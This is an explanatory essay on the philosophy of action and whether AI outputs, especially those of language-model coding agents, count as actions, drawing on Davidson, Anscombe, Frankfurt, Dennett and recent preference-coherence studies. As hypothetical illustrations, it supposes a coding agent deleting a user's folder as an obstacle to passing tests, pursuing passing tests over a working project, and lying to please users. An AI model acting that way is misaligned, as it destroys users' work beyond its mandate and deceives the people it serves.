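# When an AI System's Output Counts as an Action

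## What separates an action from a mere happening

In the philosophy of action, an action is something an agent does, while a mere happening is an event that occurs to or within the agent. Kicking a ball is an action, but the jerk of a leg under a doctor's hammer is a mere happening, even though the leg swings forward in both cases. Philosophers developed the distinction for people and, less often, for animals. It now also comes up for artificial intelligence, because programs that run on language models edit files, execute commands and send messages with little supervision, and people describe the results with verbs of action such as "deleted", "refused" and "lied".

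People who think AI systems literally act give different reasons. Some point to how well one can predict these systems by attributing beliefs and goals to them. Others point to how the systems learned their behaviour, to the complexity of the mechanism, or to findings about the internal causes of particular outputs. Sceptics answer that an output is merely an event in a machine, even if action verbs are a convenient way to describe it. The dispute is hard to settle partly because philosophers have never agreed on what makes a human movement an action.

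Philosophers usually start from a question in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which is what remains if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. On a common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry calls contested, the answer is some factor that is present when a voter raises his arm but missing when a sleeper's arm goes up because somebody tickles him. That factor is unlikely to be the pattern of movement, since an action can look the same as an accident. In *Philosophical Theories of Action*, a set of lecture notes, a man called Buster sees how much sympathy a fall on the stairs can earn and expertly throws himself down them. His fall is an action even though it looks like any other accident.

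Critics of the common reading doubt its assumption that an action consists of a movement plus some separable ingredient.

### Reasons, knowledge and guidance

The most widely accepted answer, from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, is that an action differs from a mere happening in having the right kind of cause. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he argued that when someone acts for a reason, the reason consists of a "pro attitude" (any want, urge, value or sense of duty that favours actions of some kind) and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason and held that it causes the action.

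Davidson's argument depends on what it means to act because of a reason. A man may have two reasons for going to the barber: he wants a haircut, and he wants a bottle of the cream soda that the shop also sells. Suppose he went for the haircut. The soda would also have justified the trip, but it does not explain it. According to Davidson, the difference is that the man's desire for a haircut, together with his belief that he could get one there, caused the trip, and his desire and belief about the soda did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to explain the difference. A few appeal to what would have happened otherwise: the man would have gone even if there had been no soda, and would have stayed at home if he had not needed a haircut. They deny that such facts must depend on causes.

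In a later essay, *Agency* (1971), Davidson used the idea that one event can have many descriptions to distinguish actions from mere happenings. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, but he intended it only under some of these descriptions. On Davidson's view, an event is a person's action if they did it intentionally under at least one description. Someone who deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still her action because she meant to empty the cup. If another person jiggles her hand and makes the coffee spill, she has not acted.

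A mistake can therefore be an action. Nobody can misread a sign or miscalculate a sum on purpose, because making such a mistake means failing at what one was trying to do. But someone who misreads a sign is still reading it, and someone who miscalculates a sum is still calculating. So an AI system's error does not by itself show that the output was something that merely happened to the system.

An action can also be described in terms of its consequences, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. Davidson imagined a naval officer who presses a button to have a steward bring tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the *Bismarck*, though he didn't intend to. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but sinking it would not have been his action.

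In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions without appealing to their causes. She held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense "in which the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that" or if the movement was involuntary. It still applies if the person answers "For no particular reason".

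In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down, and in doing so works a pump, refills the water supply of a house and poisons the people who live there. If asked why he is doing any one of these things, he can answer with the next. Anscombe argued that this order of means and ends is what makes his action intentional, and that calling an action intentional does not describe an extra feature that it has at the time.

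The man also knows without observation what he is doing. An onlooker has to read the blackboard to learn what someone is writing on it, but the writer does not. Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following him. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what the shopper did. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopper's list because it sets the standard her action has to meet.

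As Hunter notes in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, Davidson kept the idea that an action may be intentional under one description and not under another. But he weakened the demand for knowledge, requiring only that the agent know what he is doing under some description. A man who writes with ten sheets of carbon paper under his page may be making ten copies intentionally even though he knows only that he is trying, not whether he is succeeding.

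In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt turned from what precedes a movement to what happens during it. According to the passages Di Nucci quotes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, a movement is an action if it is under the agent's guidance while it occurs. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car coasts downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver, content with its speed and direction, may never touch the wheel or the brake. The car still moves under his guidance because he is ready to intervene and able to do so with some success. In Frankfurt's terms, behaviour is purposive when adjustments are available to compensate for whatever might push it off course.

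Behaviour can be purposive without being an action. In an example that Carter repeats from Frankfurt, a person's pupil widens as the light fades, but a mechanism in the eye guides the widening, not the person. Frankfurt therefore needs an action's guiding mechanism to be the agent's own in a sense that the eye's mechanism is not, and that sense is hard to state.

### The climber

The case that has given the causal answer the most trouble comes from Davidson himself, in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands open. His desire and belief cause the movement they would justify, but he does not let go intentionally, and he may not have acted at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

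A second example in the same essay is less damaging than the climber's case, which concerns whether the climber acted at all. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired on purpose, so he acted, and the only mistake would be to call the killing intentional.

Philosophers have proposed many ways to repair the causal account of action. One proposal is that an intention must be the immediate cause of the movement. Another is that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. The climber who lets go without choosing to would have opened his hands in the same way even if the rope had been stickier or he had realised that a safety latch fastened it to his hips, whereas someone who chose to let go would have adjusted. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, and the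 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution since.

Di Nucci draws a bolder conclusion. He argues that the climber case bothers people because the climber has lost control, so control must distinguish actions from other events, and a theory that looks only at causal history leaves it out. He concedes that this does not follow automatically, since a defender of the causal theory might try to explain control itself in terms of causes. Kieran Setiya, for example, requires that the agent's desire both cause the behaviour and continue to guide it towards its object, which brings the causal answer much closer to Frankfurt's. For an AI system, finding an internal state that resembles a reason and caused the output would therefore not be enough to show that the output was an action. One would also want to know how the state caused the output, and what would have happened if circumstances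 had changed midway.

### Grades of agency

Frankfurt had another reason for keeping beliefs and intentions out of his account. A spider is active when it walks across the floor, but not when somebody moves its legs with strings. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out his reasoning. The contrast between actions and mere happenings is the same in the lives of spiders as in human lives. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people either.

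The step most open to doubt is the claim that the two contrasts are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry suggests that a defender of the causal theory could reply that it describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. On that reading, the spider shows that there is agency without intention, but it does not undermine the theory's account of human intentional action.

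Three concepts need to be kept separate. Minimal agency is the capacity to perform actions, and it doesn't require reflection, language or morality. An intentional action is one done for a reason, under some description that the agent has in mind. Moral agency is the capacity to recognise and respond to moral reasons, and most philosophers think that moral responsibility requires it. A cat stalking a bird is acting with a goal, but it would be unreasonable to blame it. Similarly, an AI system might act without being morally responsible for anything, and its lack of moral understanding would not be evidence that it had not acted.

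Researchers disagree about how simple a system can be and still have minimal agency, the lowest grade. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) attribute it to bacteria, which have no mental representation of goals. But they define minimal agency more narrowly than this report does, requiring an agent to regulate its exchanges with the environment and sustain itself through metabolism. By that definition, present artificial systems lack even the minimal agency that bacteria have. Frankfurt's account does not require metabolism.

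At the next grade up, the difficulty is whether a machine has beliefs and desires at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes them to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behavior, while most defenders of the causal theory require the right internal states with the right contents. In 1982, when no machine wrote fluent prose, Davidson required competence in a language and so confined such attitudes to human beings.

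### How a language model produces an output

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. The function contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, software runs enormous quantities of text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. In later stages, people, other models or automatic checks score the model's answers, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Such a model is a learned system because data and feedback, rather than rules written by a programmer, set most of its behaviour.

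When someone uses the model, the weights normally stay fixed. Each token of the text so far becomes a long list of numbers, and layer after layer of the network transforms the lists. These intermediate numbers, the activations, differ with every input, and they are mostly what researchers mean by a model's internal states. The last layer yields a score *z* for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

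p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A separate piece of code then draws one token at random in accordance with these probabilities. This step is sampling. The new token joins the text, and the computation runs again to produce the one after it. (The operator can also have the code take the most probable token every time, which removes this source of chance.)

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Five tokens with a probability of 0.25 each have a joint probability of 0.25⁵, or a little under 0.001. Most long texts that a model writes are improbable in this way, so a tiny probability for a whole command does not necessarily mean that it was a freak event. To judge that, one has to look at how the rest of the probability was spread over the alternatives.

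A language model by itself only produces text. To build a coding agent, engineers add software that finds commands in the text, runs them on a computer and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. They call the whole system an agent, but that name doesn't establish whether it has agency in the philosophical sense. Davidson concluded his discussion of human action by writing, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." If a language model has any counterpart to a bodily movement, it is the output of tokens, and what follows depends on the surrounding software.

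### The deleted folder

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to make a software project's failing tests pass. Tests are small programs that check whether parts of the project work. The agent runs a series of commands, and afterward a folder the user wanted to keep is gone. The deletion might have happened in any of the following ways.

- (a) The garbled command: the model wrote a command to delete one temporary file inside the folder. A fault in the software that passes commands on cut off the end of the file's path, and the operating system deleted the whole folder.
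- (b) The unlikely draw: the model gave the deletion command a probability of 0.001 and nearly all the rest to commands that would have left the folder alone. The draw fell on the deletion.
- (c) The inserted command: somebody else wrote the deletion command into the model's output, at the place where the model's own next command would have stood, and the software ran it.
- (d) The plan: internal states of the model represented the folder as an obstacle to passing the tests, and the model selected deletion for that reason.

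In the last three cases, the user sees the same line of text in the log. Davidson, Anscombe and Frankfurt did not write about systems like this one, so reaching any verdict means extending their accounts and assuming, for the sake of argument, that such a system could have attitudes, knowledge or guidance of its own.

Davidson's examples support two different verdicts on the garbled command, even though it looks like the plainest accident of the four. If the fault is like a jiggled hand, the agent did not delete the folder. But a jiggled hand spoils the movement itself, whereas here the model did its part correctly and the fault came afterwards. That is more like the officer who tried to ring for tea. If the model wrote its command intentionally, then by the accordion effect the agent deleted the folder, though unintentionally. One can avoid this conclusion by counting the faulty software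 as part of the agent, so that the fault becomes something like a spasm, but then one has to say where the agent ends. For Anscombe, the deletion is not intentional, because the agent's answer to "Why are you deleting the folder?" is "I did not know I was doing that". On Frankfurt's account, it is a mere happening if the agent had no means of catching the error before the folder was gone.

The deletion of the folder was an unlikely draw, but an unlikely event can still have a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* entry recounts her example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter beside some radioactive material. Nothing determines whether the counter will reach the critical reading, yet if the bomb explodes, that arrangement caused the explosion. In the same sense, the model's internal states caused the deletion, since they gave it a probability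 of 0.001 when they might have given it practically none. Davidson would also require that those states favoured the deletion in the way a reason does. We can't tell from the probability whether they did, because it may have come from a faint tendency to clear obstacles out of the way or from nothing that would make sense of deleting anything.

Anscombe's supermarket lists suggest how her account would treat the draw. The model's states before the draw fitted a different command, so the deletion resembles a wrong item in the basket, an error in the performance. Knowledge is a further complication, because the draw takes place outside the network and its result reaches the model only as input to the next step, which is uncomfortably close to observation. Frankfurt's test depends on the later tokens. A command usually runs to several tokens, and after a stray first one the model might still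 have turned the line into something harmless. The comparison with the driver coasting downhill is fair if the model tends to make such corrections and was able to make one here, but not if the rest of the command would have followed regardless.

The inserted command is the case most like a jiggled hand. The intruder's beliefs and desires caused the deletion, so on Davidson's view it is the intruder's action. The same is true on Frankfurt's view, unless the deletion was slow and the agent could have stopped it. Anscombe's question "Why?" does not properly apply to the coding agent, which did not issue the command. A user who asks the model why it deleted the folder may well still get a fluent reason, because the inserted line appears in the text among the model's own earlier output, but that answer is not enough to show that the question applied. Anscombe raised the general point when she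 asked whether a man can determine his intentions just by what he says they are.

The plan fits all three accounts best. One state functions as a belief that deleting the folder will make the tests pass, another functions as a pro attitude towards their passing, and together they cause the command. Asking "why?" gives a series of answers, as in the pump example. The agent runs the command to delete the folder, deletes the folder to remove the obstacle, and removes the obstacle to make the tests pass. To test for guidance, one can ask whether the agent would have tried another route if the operating system had denied it permission.

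Even so, the description of the case rests on the assumptions that would be hardest to establish. A representation of the folder as an obstacle might raise the probability of a deletion command only because words for obstacles and words for removal often occur together in the training text. The representation would then have caused the deletion much as the climber's thought caused his hands to open, and it would be false to say that the deletion happened "for that reason". A mechanism that tries a second route when the first one fails might be the agent's guidance, or it might be a more elaborate version of the pupil's automatic response to light. And a sceptic can accept every causal claim in the description and still deny that the states are beliefs or desires.

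## The intentional stance as a test of agency

Dennett would reply to such a sceptic that if we can reliably predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then it has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to dispute. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It is the most direct route to concluding that AI systems act, because it requires no knowledge of what goes on inside them.

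### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player predicts the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electricity from the keyboard to the printer. This would succeed in principle but take a hopeless amount of work. From the design stance, the player follows the instructions in the computer's program and assumes that every part works as its makers intended. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives the hands. From the intentional stance, the player works out the best move available, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the computer's information about the board, and expects the computer to make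 it.

The easier methods are also riskier. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks, and an intentional-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks or its program plays badly. According to Dennett, only the physical stance lets anyone predict a malfunction. He regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person could take the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while improving its program and the physical stance while repairing it.

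Ten years later, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) broke the intentional stance into steps. One decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs. One credits the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, a man may be wrong about something because a clever and apparently honest friend told him it was so. The desires start from a basic list, which for people includes survival, food and comfort, and extend to whatever the system believes will help it get those things.

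Suppose the coding agent from the deletion cases has just run the failing tests, and the error message names a missing configuration file. The message is in the agent's input, so we credit the agent with believing that the file is missing. Its user asked for passing tests, so we credit it with wanting them to pass. We then expect it to find or create the file and run the tests again. Anyone can predict this without knowing any of the model's weights, though nobody could predict the exact command the agent will type. Predictions about people have the same limit. Dennett noted that the intentional stance won't give us the exact words of a politician's speech, but that we may be very confident about which side he will take.

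### What a perfect physicist would miss

An obvious objection is that people need the intentional stance only because they can't do the physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this with Dennett by imagining Martians who find human beings as simple as engineers find thermostats. The Martians predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone, down to the ink marks that record the day's closing prices. If they can do this without attributing beliefs and desires to us, it seems that we are believers only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

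Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or a different broker could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian who doesn't see what these possible events have in common has missed something real about the world.

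Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who lacks the concepts of belief and desire. A woman answers the telephone and says, in effect, that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and should pick up some wine. The human listener predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by computing a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

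*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Dennett's example is a set of six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots in alternating bars and corrupted with a different amount of random noise. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is a shorter description as long as the exceptions don't take too many bits to list.

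Information theory supplies the price of the exceptions. If a share *n* of the dots is wrong, the best code needs roughly this many bits to record which ones:

900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)]

With 1% of the dots wrong, specifying the errors takes about 73 bits, far fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot. With 25% wrong, it takes about 730 bits, which is still a saving. At 50%, it takes the full 900, and there is no pattern left to describe. Whether a pattern exists therefore depends on the data, though people's eyes and interests affect which patterns they notice or care about.

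Dennett then applied this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so one could in principle play chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could guess its next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The whole grid is visible, and the chess player contains nothing that the rule leaves out. The example fits a language model fairly well, because an engineer can read all of the model's weights.

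### Whether prediction is enough

The argument for AI agency can now be set out in three lines.

1. Anything that is usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance is an intentional system, with beliefs and desires.
2. Some AI systems are usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance.
3. Therefore some AI systems are intentional systems.

The first premise takes its wording from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), where he made it true by definition. The argument needs a second premise to get from intentional systems to actions, namely that such a system acts when it does what its beliefs and desires would lead one to expect. Dennett took this for granted and described the chess player in the Game of Life as performing intentional actions. The argument does not extend to moral agency. Dennett remarked in 1971 that we treat chess computers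 as intentional systems whatever their position in the community of moral agents.

The premise is also stronger than what he first claimed. In 1971 he said only that ascribing beliefs and desires to intentional systems helps to predict them, and left aside whether they really have any. By 1981 he held that any system this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, and concludes that adopting it is no evidence of real intentionality. That is a fair reading of the 1971 paper, but it overlooks the 1981 claim, which the argument needs.

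The first premise may be too permissive. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excluded it because ascribing this belief and desire tells us nothing new. We already knew the lectern would stay put and made them up to fit. The thermostat is harder to exclude, and he accepted it as a very poor example of a believer. It can have perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and even these are not really about heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it a way to see occupants shivering, some geographical information and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and its states would become more definitely about the temperature of the room.

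Jonathan Bennett wanted a clearer boundary. A thermostat closes its switch in the same way every time, so one mechanical explanation covers everything it does. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* Bennett doubted that physiology would reveal anything that those behaviours share and others lack. Only the description "looking for food" unites them. The thermostat fails this test, which he called the unity condition. A coding agent might meet it if it responds to one error message by editing code, to another by installing a missing library and to a third by changing a setting, since what these responses share is that they help to get the software's tests to pass.

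Ned Block raised a more radical objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, arguing that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His target was the view that a system is intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to anything one might say to it. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass any conversational test that fits into an hour, yet it only looks up its answers, and any sense in them comes from the people who compiled the list.

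The intentional stance predicts this machine's behaviour as well as it predicts a talkative person's, so the first premise implies that the machine has beliefs. *Real Patterns* contrasts a short description of a pattern with a list of every dot in it. The machine's behaviour has a short description, while its internals correspond to the dot-by-dot list.

Dennett's defenders can point out that nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation. If each of the fifty remarks in a conversation could be any of a hundred sensible sentences, the machine would have to store 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett himself argued that his criterion, though it looks shallow, severely restricts how a true believer can work inside, because a real system that copes with a varied world must be organised in a way that reflects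 that world. *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different reply, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

However, Block needs only a possible case, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If his machine is conceivable, being predictable cannot be the same thing as having beliefs, though it may still be good evidence of belief in things that actually exist.

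Some sceptics think that language models are close to Block's machine, storing answers and returning them with small changes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite two experiments against this view. In one, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The model played just as well in games with that opening. In the other, a network learned addition on a clock face. At first it got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, as a look-up table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it was accurate on the new sums too, having learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers.

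Another objection is that the intentional stance makes agency a matter of the observer's convenience. Dennett answered that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact. The word "usefully" still leaves some dependence on the observer, because what is useful to a novice may be useless to an engineer. In Dennett's example of two gamblers, Jones bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown bets on a complicated one and makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett saw no need to say that either is wrong. Two observers could likewise ascribe different desires to the same coding agent and both predict it well.

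A forum post, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, concludes that we should ask how much sense it makes to treat a given AI system as an agent, rather than whether it is one. This suits the thermostat but is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the coding agent acted when it deleted a folder or merely malfunctioned.

### List's repair

The philosopher Christian List thinks we can keep most of Dennett's method without using it to define agency. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that if the intentional stance explains a system well, and especially if we cannot explain the system without it, that is evidence that the system really is an agent. He compares this to how physicists argue for gravity. Assuming that gravity exists explains a great deal, which is evidence that it does exist, but nobody thinks gravity is just the success of that explanation.

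Block's machine is then a much weaker objection. Like a person with a forged licence, it is a case in which good evidence points to a false conclusion. The limits of observers are also less troubling, because they affect what evidence people have but not whether a system is an agent.

If predictability is only a sign of agency, we still need an account of what agency is. List defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs and desires, where beliefs represent how things are and desires represent or rank how they might be. Under this definition, an agent must have states that really represent something. Dennett's definition was attractive partly because it avoided the question of whether a system has such states.

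Another problem is that evidence can be weak or misleading. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive because an examiner has watched them do it. Nobody has independently checked which machines are agents, so List has to rely on the comparison with gravity, where we accept a hypothesis because it explains more than its rivals. One rival hypothesis about language models is that they reproduce patterns from text written by human agents, which would make them sound as if they had goals whether or not they did.

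Freire and colleagues make the sceptic's best case here. In a classic experiment, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described it as a story of pursuit, fear and escape. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words, credited it with understanding. A more fluent machine might only strengthen the illusion. But List's evidence is that talk of beliefs and desires succeeds in explaining behaviour, not that people readily use it. To answer the sceptic, List's followers would have to show that such talk predicts what a system does better than the best account without it. One can also make this comparison mathematically.

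### Whether language models have stable goals

The second premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a system with beliefs and desires needs both internal states that represent the world and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have such representations but leave open whether the models have the dispositions. Dennett's argument depends on the dispositions. On views like his, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them.

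Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system that only produces text can still have goals, since a human who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments in which models played economic games. In one game, a player proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as proposer. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as responder once it had been the proposer. Coding agents are better evidence because they break a task into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails, often following a list they wrote at the start.

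Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. A user's prompt sets the agent's goals, and each session begins with no memory of earlier ones, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. Neither point seems to count against minimal agency. An employee who does what her manager asks is still acting, and so is someone with amnesia. More seriously, they follow the philosopher Raphaël Millière in suggesting that training leaves a model with shallow tendencies that compete with one another and depend on the prompt. If so, the goals one ascribes to an agent may be a patchwork, and the intentional stance will often fail.

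They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Murray Shanahan and colleagues prefer to say that it plays roles. A defender could say that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in a poem that another agent wrote. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the outputs, some of which would then be lies. The second suggestion risks repeating the mistake about the lectern, because almost any answer could count as an attempt to please. The hypothesis predicts nothing until somebody specifies which answers it rules out.

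Researchers have tested the stability of models' preferences by making them choose between outcomes. If an agent's preferences are coherent, they can be described by a utility function, which assigns a number u(A) to each outcome A so that the agent chooses A over B exactly when u(A) > u(B). No such function exists for an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. Tossing a coin for each of these three choices produces a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

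In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more decisively, and more consistently across different versions of the same comparison. Their choices also fit a utility function better, and in the largest models the probability of a preference cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1%.

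*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. It fitted a utility function to some of each model's choices and used that function to predict the rest. Across the 28 combinations of model and subject, the predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case, where guessing would give 50%. The paper then used the resulting rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its main result, as the title says, was that the preferences fail to become incentives. This is awkward for the second premise, because a desire that appears in questionnaire answers but makes no difference to conduct is hardly a desire in Dennett's sense.

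Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models' coherence by changing the options. Someone who prefers an extra week of holiday to a bonus should normally also prefer two extra weeks to the same bonus. Likewise, a model that prefers A to B should prefer an improved version of A to B. Even the most capable models they tested were significantly incoherent by this standard, and coherence did not seem to grow with capability, contrary to what the earlier results had suggested.

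A related test used numbers instead of choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examined six models' estimates of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much that person would pay. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. But the models were judging someone else's preferences, and an agent can be a poor judge of another person's tastes while having steady goals of its own.

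The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because a utility function may predict a model's answers to more questions of the same kind but fail when the options change. Some incoherence does not rule out agency either. The intentional stance starts by assuming perfect rationality, and Dennett expected to weaken that assumption, as we must with people. He did not say how many revisions would be too many. The premise currently looks most secure for coding agents working on ordinary tasks and least secure for the broad values that questionnaires are meant to reveal.

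An observer whose predictions have all been right so far may still be wrong in new situations. Suppose one observer says that the coding agent wants the project to work, and another says that it wants the tests to pass. As long as repairing the code is the easiest way to pass the tests, both make the same predictions and both are right. Their predictions differ only when a shortcut appears, such as deleting a folder that makes a test fail, and the agent may delete the folder before anyone learns which observer was right.

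We face the same uncertainty about people and animals, but Dennett had a partial answer for living things. Natural selection has shaped them to respond appropriately to at least the more common events in their environment, so we can expect them to keep doing so there. Training might justify a similar expectation for a learned system, but only in conditions like those it was trained in. A defender can insist that the first premise covers only systems that are predictable in new cases as well as old ones. A record of successful predictions would then be only evidence that a system qualifies.

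### One deletion

The intentional stance describes patterns over many events, whereas each of the four deletion cases concerns one. An output can fit the pattern without being the agent's action. In the case of the inserted command, an intruder who knew the agent well could insert exactly the command that the agent's supposed goals and information would lead one to expect. The deletion would fit the pattern perfectly and would still be the intruder's action. An action can also break the pattern. If a patient man loses his temper for the first time in his life and slams a door, slamming it is still his action, even though it is out of character.

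In the case of the garbled command, the intentional stance predicts that the agent will delete one temporary file, and the prediction fails. An observer would then turn to the design or physical stance, as Dennett recommended for breakdowns, and find the fault in the software that relayed the command. That fault explains why the folder disappeared, but it doesn't settle whether the agent deleted the folder unintentionally, as the officer sank the *Bismarck*.

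The unlikely draw may be part of a pattern even if it looks like noise, because observers can disagree about which is which, as the two gamblers do. If engineers reran the agent 10,000 times from the same point, they should expect about ten deletions at that step. If they then varied the project, they might find that deletion is more likely when the folder blocks the tests and less likely when it doesn't. An observer like Brown could use that to bet better than one like Jones, and would have some reason to ascribe to the agent a weak tendency to clear obstacles. Dennett might well say that there is no answer to whether this particular draw expressed that tendency.

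The intentional stance is most useful for interpreting the plan. It makes the deletion both intelligible and predictable. But the case also includes a claim that certain internal states produced the command, and a successful prediction doesn't establish that claim. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also shows up as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett disagreed. He thought the order in what people do could be the combined effect of many small events, with no equally orderly process behind it.

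Davidson would consider it a serious omission to leave out the cause, as in the case of the man who went to the barber. Suppose the folder blocks the tests and also fills a disk on which the agent needs space, so that either would be a reason to delete it. Engineers could free some space and see whether the agent still deletes the folder, then fill the disk again and move the folder so that it no longer blocks the tests. Dennett could welcome these experiments, since what the agent would do in slightly different circumstances is part of the pattern. If the agent deleted the folder every time, he could accept that there is no fact about which of the two reasons it acted on, but Davidson would still want to know which one caused the deletion.

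## Measuring agency by comparing predictions

List compares explanations that use beliefs and desires with explanations that don't, and several researchers have tried to turn this comparison into a calculation. Each explanation assigns a probability to what the system did, and it gains support if that probability is higher than those assigned by the other explanations.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes an observer watching a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. The observer weighs two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis is a rule that determines the next output directly from what has happened so far, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heat". An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and an environment, and the observer works out which outputs would best serve the goal. Because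 agents can make mistakes, the observer assumes that the agent chooses a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

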